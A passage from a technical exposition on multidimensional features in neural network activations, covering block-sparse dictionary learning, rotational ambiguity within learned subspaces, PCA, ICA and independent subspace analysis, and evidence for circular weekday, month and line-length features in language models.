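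A penalty on dimension can help with oversized blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for a sparse autoencoder whose units are blocks, when the data contain a single feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace. With a suitable penalty, the best solution uses one block that spans exactly the feature's subspace, even if the block was allowed more dimensions. For several active features, they cite only the coherence guarantee for block orthogonal matching pursuit. That guarantee assumes a known dictionary, so it doesn't show that training will find the right blocks.

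Some identifiability results allow one feature to split into several. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, when features are nearly orthogonal and further conditions hold, any alternative factorisation of the data must express each original feature as a combination of its own separate subset of new features. A new feature therefore cannot mix two original ones.

### Alternating between grouping and fitting

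*Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar, 2010) gives a practical algorithm that requires only $k$ and the maximum block size. It starts from a dictionary of single atoms learned with K-SVD, which alternates between finding sparse coefficients and updating the atoms one by one. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

The grouping step first represents each signal with up to $kd$ atoms, ignoring blocks, and lists the signals that use each atom. Every atom starts in its own group. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two groups whose lists have the most signals in common, unless the merged group would be too large. This agglomerative clustering aims to reduce the total number of active blocks across all the signals. In one example, four signals use 2, 1, 2 and 2 atoms, for a total of seven. After two merges, each signal uses a single block,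 and the total falls to four.

The fitting step finds new coefficients with block orthogonal matching pursuit, then updates the blocks one at a time. For each block, it takes the signals that use that block and subtracts the contributions of all other blocks. The $d$ directions that best fit what is left (the leading singular vectors) become the block's new atoms. Rosenblum and colleagues call this step block K-SVD.

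Updating a whole block at once is important. If two atoms of a block both point along its strongest direction and their coefficients have opposite signs, updating either atom alone can leave both unchanged. The block then never captures its second direction. Block K-SVD updates the atoms together and finds both directions in one step.

The tests used random dictionaries in 30 dimensions with 20 blocks of three atoms. Each of the 50 trials used 5,000 signals, each with two active blocks. Without noise, the algorithm recovered 93% of the blocks, while K-SVD failed to recover the dictionary. Block K-SVD with a fixed, arbitrary grouping also consistently failed, so the grouping had to be learned. The data contained about 26 signals for each pair of blocks, compared with the 951 that the worst-case argument above requires.

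The advantage disappeared with more noise or more active blocks. When the noise had at least a tenth of the signal's energy, K-SVD reconstructed the data more accurately than even a method that knew the true blocks. This was probably because its more flexible choice of atoms let it fit the noise, rather than because it found better features. Without noise, the full algorithm performed nearly as well as the method that knew the blocks when there were up to three active blocks, but not when there were four or more.

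Grouping was easier when the true atoms were already known. Without noise, the grouping step then recovered every block for $k$ up to 5. At $k = 6$ it failed, although its groups gave the lowest possible number of active blocks, so minimizing the objective doesn't guarantee the right groups. Rosenblum and colleagues attribute the failure to the initial choice of atoms for each signal, but $k = 6$ is also the first value that violates the bound $n \geq 2kd$, since $2kd = 36$ and $n = 30$.

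They also tried data whose block sizes differed from the maximum. With 12 blocks of three atoms and 12 of two, the algorithm worked better when they based the initial number of atoms per signal on the smaller size but still allowed blocks of three. With 30 planes and the maximum size wrongly set to three, it still recovered a considerable part of the blocks. *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (2025) uses the same grouping and fitting steps to separate mixed signals into their sources.

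For language models, counting shared signals has a weakness. Suppose that, out of 10,000 activations, the two weekday atoms are active in the same 100 and a third atom is active in all of them. Each weekday atom then shares 100 activations with its true partner and 100 with the third atom, so the counts don't determine which atoms to merge.

### Grouping by co-activation

Bhalla and colleagues address this problem by fitting an Ising model to the activation patterns of a sparse autoencoder's latents. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The logarithm of a pattern's probability under the model is $\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j$, up to a constant. Here $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$ after allowing for all the others. Latents that jointly span one block should have positive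 links, while latents that divide one feature among themselves exclude one another and so should have strong negative links. Grouping latents by the absolute value of $J_{ij}$ can find both arrangements.

In a synthetic test with 48 curved features in 128 dimensions, the links between latents matched the true grouping. A second test used nine latents from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising links and the probability that one latent is active given another separated the three groups most clearly. The cosine similarity of the latents' decoder directions, which earlier work had used for grouping, did not separate them.

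This failure makes sense under the block model, because the axes of a plane are arbitrary and can be perpendicular, so two atoms of the same block needn't point in similar directions. The test was small, though, with only nine latents chosen using labels. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one related to measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because a latent that responds to several features makes the links less clear.

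Better statistics can't remove the ambiguities described above. Two planes that are always active together produce the same strong links as one four-dimensional block.

### Comparing separate training runs

Researchers usually can't compare a learned dictionary with the true one, but they can compare two dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learned from the same data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two such dictionaries nearly agree, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct the data accurately and three further conditions hold. The atoms in the union of any two observed active sets must be close to orthonormal, the coefficients must be sufficiently varied, and the active sets must be sufficiently diverse. The last condition requires, among other things, that for every atom, two randomly chosen active sets sometimes share only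 that atom.

Whole blocks violate the last condition for the same reason they violate the singleton intersection property. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the weekday atoms, and we shouldn't expect two runs to find the same ones.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between runs on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 4,096 atoms with 40 active at once. With the standard design, matched atoms from different runs had an average absolute cosine of 0.81, and the runs' active sets had an overlap of 0.40 (shared atoms divided by atoms active in either run). Allowing negative coefficients raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.63. A more powerful encoder gave nearly perfect agreement on synthetic data, but on Pythia it scored lower than the standard design on both measures, even though it reconstructed the activations better.

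Two runs can learn different atoms and still find the same features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the instability arises because different sets of atoms can represent the same curved feature. If two runs find the same plane but with randomly oriented perpendicular axes, the matched atoms have an average absolute cosine of only 0.90, and 0.71 in the worst case. It would be fairer to group the atoms in each run first and then compare the subspaces by their principal angles.

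## Rotation inside a block and what can fix the axes

Two training runs can find the same plane and still disagree about its axes, because the block model gives them no reason to agree. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $T$,

$$D[\ell]\,x[\ell] = \bigl(D[\ell]\,T\bigr)\bigl(T^{-1}x[\ell]\bigr),$$

so the signal stays the same not only when we rotate the axes, as before, but also when we stretch them or make them slanted.

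If we require perpendicular unit atoms, only rotations and reflections remain. In a plane this leaves one angle and a possible flip, and in $d$ dimensions it leaves $d(d-1)/2$ angles and a possible flip. When Fel and colleagues measure how many bits a dictionary takes, they count $d(n-d)$ numbers for each block, enough to specify its subspace but not its axes. In 768 dimensions, a plane has 1,532 free parameters, and two perpendicular unit atoms that span it have 1,533, because they also specify the angle of the axes.

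Block norms and the block coherence of Eldar and colleagues don't depend on this angle, because rotating the axes changes neither lengths nor principal angles. Fel and colleagues add the converse that a block penalty unchanged by rotation can depend only on the block's norm, because any coefficient vector can be rotated or reflected onto any other of the same length.

A penalty on single entries does depend on the axes, but the axes that minimize it may mean very little. For the seven days of the week, spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, the average of $|x_1| + |x_2|$ varies only between 1.268 and 1.276 as the axes turn. It is lowest when one of the days lies on an axis, which gives seven equally good positions. Training an autoencoder with such a penalty would therefore lead to one of seven arbitrary pairs of axes because of a 0.6% difference in the penalty.

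### What unequal variances fix

To learn more from the data, we have to look at how the coefficients inside a block vary. Suppose that, in some perpendicular unit axes, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1. If we turn the axes by an angle $\varphi$, the covariance of the new coordinates is $-1.5\sin 2\varphi$, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Requiring uncorrelated coordinates therefore fixes the axes up to sign, once we order them by variance. This is principal component analysis (PCA), and Fel and colleagues use it to interpret their learned blocks instead of relying on the arbitrary axes that training produced.

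The result depends on a convention for scale. If the atoms are $2u_1$ and $u_2$ instead of $u_1$ and $u_2$, both coordinates have variance 1, and they stay uncorrelated however we rotate them. But the rotated atoms are usually not perpendicular. A 45-degree rotation gives $(2u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-2u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, whose inner product is −1.5. So PCA has a unique answer only if we require perpendicular atoms as well as uncorrelated coefficients, which assumes that angles in activation space are meaningful.

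PCA cannot fix the axes when the variances are equal. Software will still return two axes for an evenly covered circle, but they depend on sampling noise. A small imbalance in the data is enough to make the axes reproducible. If a text mentions Monday twice as often as each other day, the variance is 0.55 along Monday's direction and 0.44 across it, so the main axis runs through Monday. This axis depends on how often people write "Monday", so a different collection of texts could move it.

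Variances can also fix part of the structure inside a larger block. Fel and colleagues found that a 16-dimensional block represented the orientation of curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. As they turned a synthetic curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution split into loops in different planes. One loop went round once per turn and accounted for 59% of the variance, one went round twice (18%), and one went round three times (12%). In a control that contained only the first loop and matched noise, the two faster loops each accounted for 0.04%.

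If these loops were exact circles in perpendicular planes, the variances would come in equal pairs of about 29%, 9% and 6%. PCA would then separate the three planes but leave the axes in each one arbitrary. Knowing the orientation of every curve doesn't fix the axes, because someone still has to choose which orientation counts as zero. Moving that zero by 10 degrees turns the axes by 10, 20 and 30 degrees in the three planes.

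### Independent coordinates

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for coordinates that are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. *An introduction to independent component analysis* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) explains that requiring independence removes the rotational freedom PCA leaves. The central theorem is due to Pierre Comon. As *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) states it, independent coordinates of variance 1 are unique up to order and sign if at most one of them is Gaussian.

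We can see how this works from the fourth cumulant, which for a variable $z$ with mean zero is $E[z^4] - 3E[z^2]^2$. It is zero for a Gaussian. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent with variance 1 and fourth cumulants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, the coordinate at angle $\varphi$ has fourth cumulant

$$\kappa_1\cos^4\varphi + \kappa_2\sin^4\varphi .$$

For two uniformly distributed coordinates, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 along the true axes and −0.6 halfway between them, so we can find the axes by searching for the directions where it is most extreme. We don't need a convention that the atoms are perpendicular, because we can first rescale the data to equal variances and then look for the rotation.

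Two Gaussian coordinates with equal variances give no information about the axes, since their joint density depends only on the distance from the centre. Mesters and Zwiernik point out that the same is true of every rotationally symmetric distribution, and the uniform distribution on a circle is one of them.

A more basic problem with using ICA for multidimensional features is that its main assumption, that coordinates are independent, fails for the blocks that need two dimensions. If a block has independent coordinates, it is reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, and we should probably describe it as several one-dimensional features instead.

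Weaker assumptions can still fix the axes in some of these cases. Mesters and Zwiernik consider $x = \tau\eta$, where the coordinates of $\eta$ are independent and share a random strength $\tau$. A block might behave like this if some tokens express the whole feature more strongly than others. The coordinates of $x$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because a large first coordinate makes a large $\tau$, and therefore a large second coordinate, more likely. Mesters and Zwiernik show that certain patterns of zeros among the higher moments or cumulants are enough to identify the axes up to sign and order.

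In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) show that pairwise mean independence alone is generally enough to identify the axes. This condition means that knowing one coordinate doesn't change the expected value of any other. If we drop it for even one ordered pair of coordinates, the remaining conditions generally don't identify the axes.

"Generally" excludes some important cases. When fourth cumulants are used to fix the axes, Ribot and colleagues prove that the axes are unique exactly when the coordinates' fourth cumulants are all different, so being non-Gaussian is no longer enough. In a plane where the two fourth cumulants are equal, axes turned by 45 degrees satisfy the same fourth-order conditions as the true ones. On the uniform circle, every pair of axes satisfies the assumption, because any given value of $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ equally likely to be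 positive or negative, which makes the expected value of $x_2$ zero. The data therefore can't distinguish between them.

### Seven weekdays look like a circle

Seven points are not a uniform circle, so in principle they contain more information about the axes. However, ordinary statistics don't detect it. Take $m$ equally common points at equal spacing on a circle of radius 1, and write each one as a complex number $x_1 + ix_2 = e^{i\theta}$. Then

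$$x_1 = \frac{e^{i\theta}+e^{-i\theta}}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{e^{i\theta}-e^{-i\theta}}{2i},$$

so any product of $r$ coordinates is a combination of terms $e^{is\theta}$, where $s$ is a whole number between $-r$ and $r$. On the uniform circle, every such term averages to zero except the one with $s = 0$. On the $m$ points, the average is

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}e^{2\pi i sj/m} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m \text{ divides } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

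If $r < m$, the only multiple of $m$ between $-r$ and $r$ is zero. The $m$ points therefore have the same moments as the uniform circle at every order below $m$.

Seven weekdays evenly spaced on the unit circle have the same moments as the uniform distribution on that circle up to order six. Their covariance matrix is half the identity, and after rescaling to variance 1 the fourth cumulant is −1.5 in every direction. Neither PCA nor an ICA method based on fourth-order statistics can therefore find preferred axes. For twelve evenly spaced months, the moments first differ from those of the circle at order twelve.

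The seventh moment of a weekday's coordinate at angle $\varphi$ from Monday is $\cos(7\varphi)/64$, whereas for the circle it is zero. This difference is small, and noise in the angles quickly weakens it. The average of $\cos 7\theta$ is a more direct measure, and it equals 1 for seven exact points. If each angle has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the average falls to 0.47, and at 20 degrees it falls to 0.05. The seven clusters would still be fairly distinct at 20 degrees, because neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart.

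Even complete knowledge of the distribution does not fully fix the axes, because seven rotations and seven reflections map the set of days onto itself. If we put the first axis through a day, we still have seven days to choose from and two directions for the second axis. If we know which point is which day, we can put the first axis through Monday and point the second towards Tuesday. This convention fixes the axes but gives no information about how the network uses the plane.

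Unequal frequencies reduce the number of symmetries. If Saturday and Sunday are equally common, and the other five days are equally common but rarer, only two symmetries remain. One leaves everything in place, and the other swaps Saturday with Sunday, Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Thursday. If all seven frequencies differ, only the first remains. Uneven spacing can also remove symmetries.

### Independent subspaces

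Independence can also hold between blocks rather than inside them. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, observed that the ICA model has a unique solution if we describe each component by the line it lies on instead of by a vector along that line. Cardoso then allowed components to occupy larger subspaces, a generalisation now known as independent subspace analysis.

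Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, applied a version of it to natural images. They looked for subspaces that made the lengths of an image's projections onto them as independent as possible. These lengths barely changed when a pattern shifted slightly, much like the responses of complex cells in the visual cortex. The lengths are block norms, so they do not depend on the choice of axes within a block.

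Without a further condition, the decomposition has a trivial solution that treats the whole signal as one component. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, therefore requires each component to be irreducible, meaning that no change of coordinates splits off an independent part. (Unlike the definition of Engels and colleagues, this one doesn't also exclude mixtures of features that never occur together.)

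Weekdays pass this test. If two coordinates of a finite set of points are independent, the points form a complete grid in those coordinates. A grid with more than two rows or columns has three points on a line, which is impossible on a circle. So evenly spaced, equally common points that span a plane can have independent coordinates only if there are exactly four of them, and there are seven weekdays. The four seasons could fail the test. With axes turned by 45 degrees, each season would have coordinates $(\pm 0.71, \pm 0.71)$, and the two signs would be independent. A circle of seasons could therefore consist of two yes-or-no features, and ICA would find their axes.

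Gutch and Theis (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility*, give the uniqueness theorem:

*If a random vector has finite covariance and no independent Gaussian component, its decomposition into independent, irreducible components is unique, up to the order of the components and an invertible change of coordinates inside each one.*

They sketch a proof. Suppose we split the vector into two independent groups of coordinates, and an irreducible component $S$ contributes to each group through a matrix. The two contributions together must contain all the information in $S$, so the ranks of the two matrices add up to at least the dimension of $S$. Suppose both ranks are nonzero. If they add up to exactly that dimension, $S$ splits into two independent parts, which contradicts irreducibility. If they add up to more, some part of $S$ affects both groups, and the groups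 can be independent only if $S$ contains a Gaussian component. The theorem excludes both possibilities, so every component lies entirely in one group. We can then match the smallest component of one decomposition to a component of the other, remove both and repeat.

When Gaussian components are present, the theorem still identifies the space they span together, but not how to divide it, because rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance gives independent Gaussians again.

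If a weekday and a month are always active together, block sparsity can't separate their planes. If the two also vary independently, the theorem lets us recover both planes, because only the true pair gives independent components. We still can't recover the axes inside each plane.

This result requires the components to be linearly independent, so a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 planes, and superposition is excluded. Related features also tend to occur together, and if the choice of month affects the choice of weekday, the theorem may give one four-dimensional component for both. Whether a block is active is also part of its distribution, so two features that tend to be active in the same sentences are dependent, even if their positions are independent whenever both are active.

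With a finite sample, some dependence always remains by chance. Gutch and Theis tested how much this matters by mixing a three-dimensional wireframe cube with a two-dimensional disc, using 10,000 points and 200,000 random rotations. They measured the remaining dependence between the two groups with fourth cumulants and found three regions where it was low, one of them around the right solution. This rough search could easily have missed the right solution, because a wrong one scored slightly better than the best candidate near it (0.0107 against 0.0135). After a closer search around each, the right one reached 0.0002, while the two wrong ones stayed above 0.005.

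A common shortcut is to run ordinary ICA and then group the resulting coordinates. In one of Theis's examples, with a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional component, three ICA algorithms never recovered the original axes in 100 runs, but two of them recovered the subspaces. Theis also gave a method for finding unknown block sizes. On artificial noisy matrices, it recovered ten blocks of one to six dimensions each.

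Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2006) prove in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that the shortcut works for certain distributions, including elliptically symmetric ones and two-dimensional ones that are unchanged by a quarter turn. A uniform circle satisfies both conditions and twelve evenly distributed months satisfy the second, but seven weekdays satisfy neither. The shortcut may still work for weekdays, since these conditions are only sufficient.

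### Axes that later layers use

So far, only the distribution of activations could fix the axes. A network's later layers can also single out directions in a plane by how they use them. A neuron that takes the activation $y$ as input computes $w^\top y$ for some weight vector $w$. If the columns of $D$ are the block's perpendicular unit atoms, the block's contribution to $w^\top y$ depends on $w$ only through the projection $DD^\top w$. Rotating the axes changes $D$ but not this projection, so the neuron's weights pick out a definite direction in the plane.

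For example, suppose this direction has length 1 and points midway between Saturday and Sunday. The neuron's input from the plane is 0.90 for Saturday and Sunday, 0.22 for Monday and Friday, −0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and −1 for Wednesday. With a threshold of 0.5, it responds only to the weekend. If all seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, no statistic of the activations would reveal the weekend direction, even though the network uses it. If nothing else uses the plane, the perpendicular direction has no effect, although it contains half of the variance.

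However, later layers don't have to use the same two perpendicular directions. Seven neurons that each point towards one of the evenly spaced weekdays give seven meaningful directions. Their total squared response to a vector in the plane is 3.5 times its squared length, whichever way it points, so such a network has no "true axes" in the plane.

InceptionV1 may offer a real example. Earlier researchers found that some families of its curve-detecting neurons repeat their response every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Fel and colleagues suggest that these neurons read from the plane in which the curve block's contribution rotates twice for each full turn of the curve. The matching periods support this explanation, but comparing the neurons' weights with that plane would be a more direct test.

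### Comparing two learned blocks

To compare two blocks without regard to their axes, we can use the projection matrix $P = DD^\top$, which maps any activation to its nearest point in the block's subspace. (This formula assumes perpendicular unit atoms. For other independent atoms, $P = DD^\dagger$.) Since $(DQ)(DQ)^\top = DD^\top$ for any rotation $Q$, every choice of axes gives the same $P$. Two blocks of dimension $d$ satisfy

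$$\|P_1-P_2\|_F^2 = 2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sin^2\theta_i ,$$

where the left side is the sum of squared differences between the entries and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. In practice we can get the angles from the small matrix $D_1^\top D_2$, as before, without forming these large ones.

*Clustering a union of linear subspaces via matrix factorization and innovation search* contrasts two ways to summarize the similarity of two subspaces in one number. The largest cosine equals 1 whenever the subspaces share a direction, while the root mean square of all the cosines equals 1 only when the subspaces are identical. The largest cosine, on which $\mu_S$ is based, is useful for judging whether an algorithm might confuse two blocks, but it can't show that two training runs found the same block.

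The last column of this table gives the difference between the atoms that remains after the best rotation.

| Two planes | Principal angles | Largest cosine | Root mean square cosine | $\lVert P_1-P_2\rVert_F$ | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane, axes turned by 30° | 0°, 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two walls that meet in a corner | 0°, 90° | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Weekday and month planes of the four-dimensional example | 45°, 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
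| Perpendicular planes | 90°, 90° | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The walls share a direction and the calendar planes share none, but both pairs have the same root mean square cosine and the same distance between projection matrices. So it is safer to report all the principal angles when blocks are small.

Larger blocks also look more similar by chance. For random subspaces of dimension $d$ in $n$ dimensions, the root mean square cosine is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. In 768 dimensions this is 0.05 for planes and 0.14 for blocks of dimension 16. If the blocks have different dimensions, we should report the dimensions too, because a plane inside a three-dimensional block has two zero angles with that block but is not the same subspace.

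Sometimes we also want to know whether two runs place the weekdays in the same arrangement inside the plane. For this we need to align the axes. The rotation or reflection $Q$ that minimises $\|D_1Q - D_2\|_F$ is

$$Q = UV^\top, \qquad\text{where}\quad D_1^\top D_2 = U\Sigma V^\top$$

is the singular value decomposition. The squared difference that remains is $2\sum_i(1-\cos\theta_i)$. After this alignment, we can compare the two runs' coefficients for the same activations. Alternatively, we can apply the same method to the coefficients directly, which also reveals differences in scale or shape that the subspaces alone would hide. A general invertible matrix would fit the coefficients better, but it could turn a circle into an ellipse and so hide a real difference.

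Either way, the comparison has to pair each activation with itself. If we match only the shapes of the two sets of points, seven evenly spaced weekdays fit equally well in 14 ways, and 13 of these mismatch some days.

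## Evidence for and against multidimensional features in language models

Whether language models contain features that need a block depends on two empirical questions. The first is whether the activations for a concept lie in a small subspace that doesn't split into simpler parts. The second is whether the model uses this geometry, since a network can place weekdays on a circle without any later layer depending on that arrangement. Many of the published results establish only the geometry.

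### What makes a feature irreducible

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a $d$-dimensional vector to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible, as before, if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Formally, the coordinates $a$ and $b$ of the two parts must have a joint distribution of one of these forms:

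$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b).$$

In the second form, which Engels and colleagues call a mixture, a share $w$ ($0 < w < 1$) of the inputs has $b = 0$, and the rest fall elsewhere, with distribution $q$. Their example is a feature that gives each breed of dog its own direction.

Taken literally, the second form covers every feature with finitely many values. Draw a line through Monday and Tuesday in the weekday plane. Two sevenths of the days lie on it and the rest don't, so seven exact weekdays are a mixture. Real activations are noisy and never fit either form exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a two-dimensional feature comes to each:

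- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. It is zero for independent coordinates. They estimate it by trying 1,000 angles and sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid.
- The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit into a thin band around some line. The band reaches 0.1 times the points' root mean square distance from the line on either side.

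An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekday feature found in GPT-2 has a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, compared with 1.95 bits and 0.29 for seven exact weekdays. A uniform circle has a mixture index of 0.22. The real feature looks less clearly irreducible than either ideal shape, although it scored better than typical groups of latents. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the indices measure only a degree of reducibility, which may be subjective.

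### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues started their search from the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder had only two atoms for the weekday plane, nearly every weekday would activate both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore expected many atoms spread around the plane, each close in direction to its neighbours. They grouped atoms by cosine similarity, reconstructed each activation from one group at a time, and examined the resulting points.

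For GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. They found groups in which weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century were arranged in circles. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among all 1,000 groups when the two indices were combined. Combining the indices differently moved the months down to 105th, so the ranking can help narrow a search but wouldn't replace looking at the plots.

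In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues linked each of 65,536 atoms to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 connected groups. Weekdays and months again formed circles, and they noticed no other clearly irreducible features. In total, they found only five circles in about 2,500 groups. They could not tell whether multidimensional features are rare, mostly have more than two dimensions, or are missed by this kind of clustering.

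### Does the model use the weekday plane?

They tested whether the models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, roughly what guessing would give, so its circles are evidence only of geometry, not of use.

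The intervention changed the activation at the token "Monday". Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations across the prompts to each day's position on a unit circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, which removed other traces of Monday. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day.

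Moving the weekday within the autoencoder's plane at layer 8 of Mistral also raised the new answer's logit (the score that determines its probability) above the original answer's, by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the task. At layer 6, the autoencoder's layer-8 plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted layer-8 plane had almost no effect. Moving the activation to other points in a fitted plane showed that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

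These experiments are good evidence that the plane carries the identity of the day to later layers, but they don't show that the model adds two days by rotating the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses a different method for the addition step. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes the ordinary sum 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

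The sum appears at layer 18 on the last token of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues took the part of that layer's activation that carries the sum in "six months after August" and copied it into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of such experiments, the model then output the predicted sum, here 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a month prompt tended to produce February. A circle for the answer couldn't be reliably detected at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

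However, the addition uses circles. For each of several periods $T$, including 2, 5 and 10, the model represents a sum $s$ at the angle $2\pi s/T$ in a plane. The addition depends mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. Changing the angles to those of another number changed the answers for months, weekdays and hours, although Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles' radii tenfold. This is causal evidence for two-dimensional features, but the planes represent numbers, and a search only for seven-day or twelve-month cycles would not have found them.

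### A plane or seven spokes

Engels and colleagues also reported that phrases like "very early on Tuesday" shift the weekday's position towards Monday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

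They then asked the model to predict an hour ("The train leaves on Wednesday at around") and moved the weekday halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same length along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has a direction that causally affects the predicted hour, but that direction does not lie along the ring.

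Activations also stay out of the gaps between days when the prompt is uncertain about the day. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", they stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days, which Gupta and colleagues call a spoke. They moved inwards as the stated odds became more even, and the average radius fell by 21% to 27%. When the researchers steered around the ring at layer 2, later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days.

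One-dimensional features that never occur together form what Engels and colleagues call a mixture. One could therefore describe the weekdays as seven one-dimensional features whose directions happen to share a plane, instead of as a single two-dimensional feature. Both descriptions need one active unit per weekday, so sparsity alone can't distinguish between them. The two-dimensional description is shorter because it needs two directions instead of seven. A plane also accommodates other words. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

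Natural text complicates the block model. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short excerpts that end in a weekday. Within the weekday plane, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius. Swapping in each of the other six days and subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter therefore came from a shift that the context applies to all seven days alike. In a block model, other active blocks produce this shift, so at least some of them aren't perpendicular to the weekday plane. Even small overlaps can move a weekday's activation a long way if there are many of them, or if one is with a very strong feature.

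### Curves that span many dimensions

The clearest case of a model using a curved feature comes from predicting where lines end in text with a fixed line width. A language model has to do this from tokens alone, without seeing the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. For each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's activations at layer 2. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

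Removing a subspace built from these directions strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. A more precise test used a prompt with 42 characters on the current line and replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. An attention head (a component that compares tokens at different positions) compares the count with the line width, which has its own curve. Before the head's transformation, vectors for equal counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. The transformation rotates one curve so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, which makes the head respond when the line is nearly full.

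The count lies on a curve, although a linear readout predicts it well ($R^2 = 0.985$). A single direction wouldn't allow this rotation, because linear maps can only stretch or shift positions on a line. Fitting 150 distinguishable values along one direction would also require either very long vectors or very small gaps. The curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths and separates neighbouring counts by bending through extra dimensions.

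"The dimension of a feature" can therefore mean two things. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers specify a point on the feature, and the linear dimension is that of the smallest subspace containing it. For example, the curve

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta)$$

has one parameter but spans six dimensions. The block size $d$ is always the linear dimension. For real activations it depends on a cut-off, since a seventh dimension might capture a little more of the variance.

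| Feature | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 1, or 0 for seven separate states | 2 | Changing the day changes the answer |
| Characters since the last line break | 1 | About 6 | Removal and replacement |
| Characters left on the line | 1 | About 2 | Removal and replacement |
| Positions in the night sky | 2 | 3 | Not tested |

The linear dimension determines how much room a feature takes. The bound $n \geq 2kd$ allows only a third as many active six-dimensional blocks as active planes. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular $d$-dimensional subspaces that fit in an $n$-dimensional space grows at least exponentially with $n/d^2$. Replacing planes with six-dimensional blocks divides that exponent by nine. This is only a lower bound on the capacity, but it suggests why a network might learn low-dimensional features.

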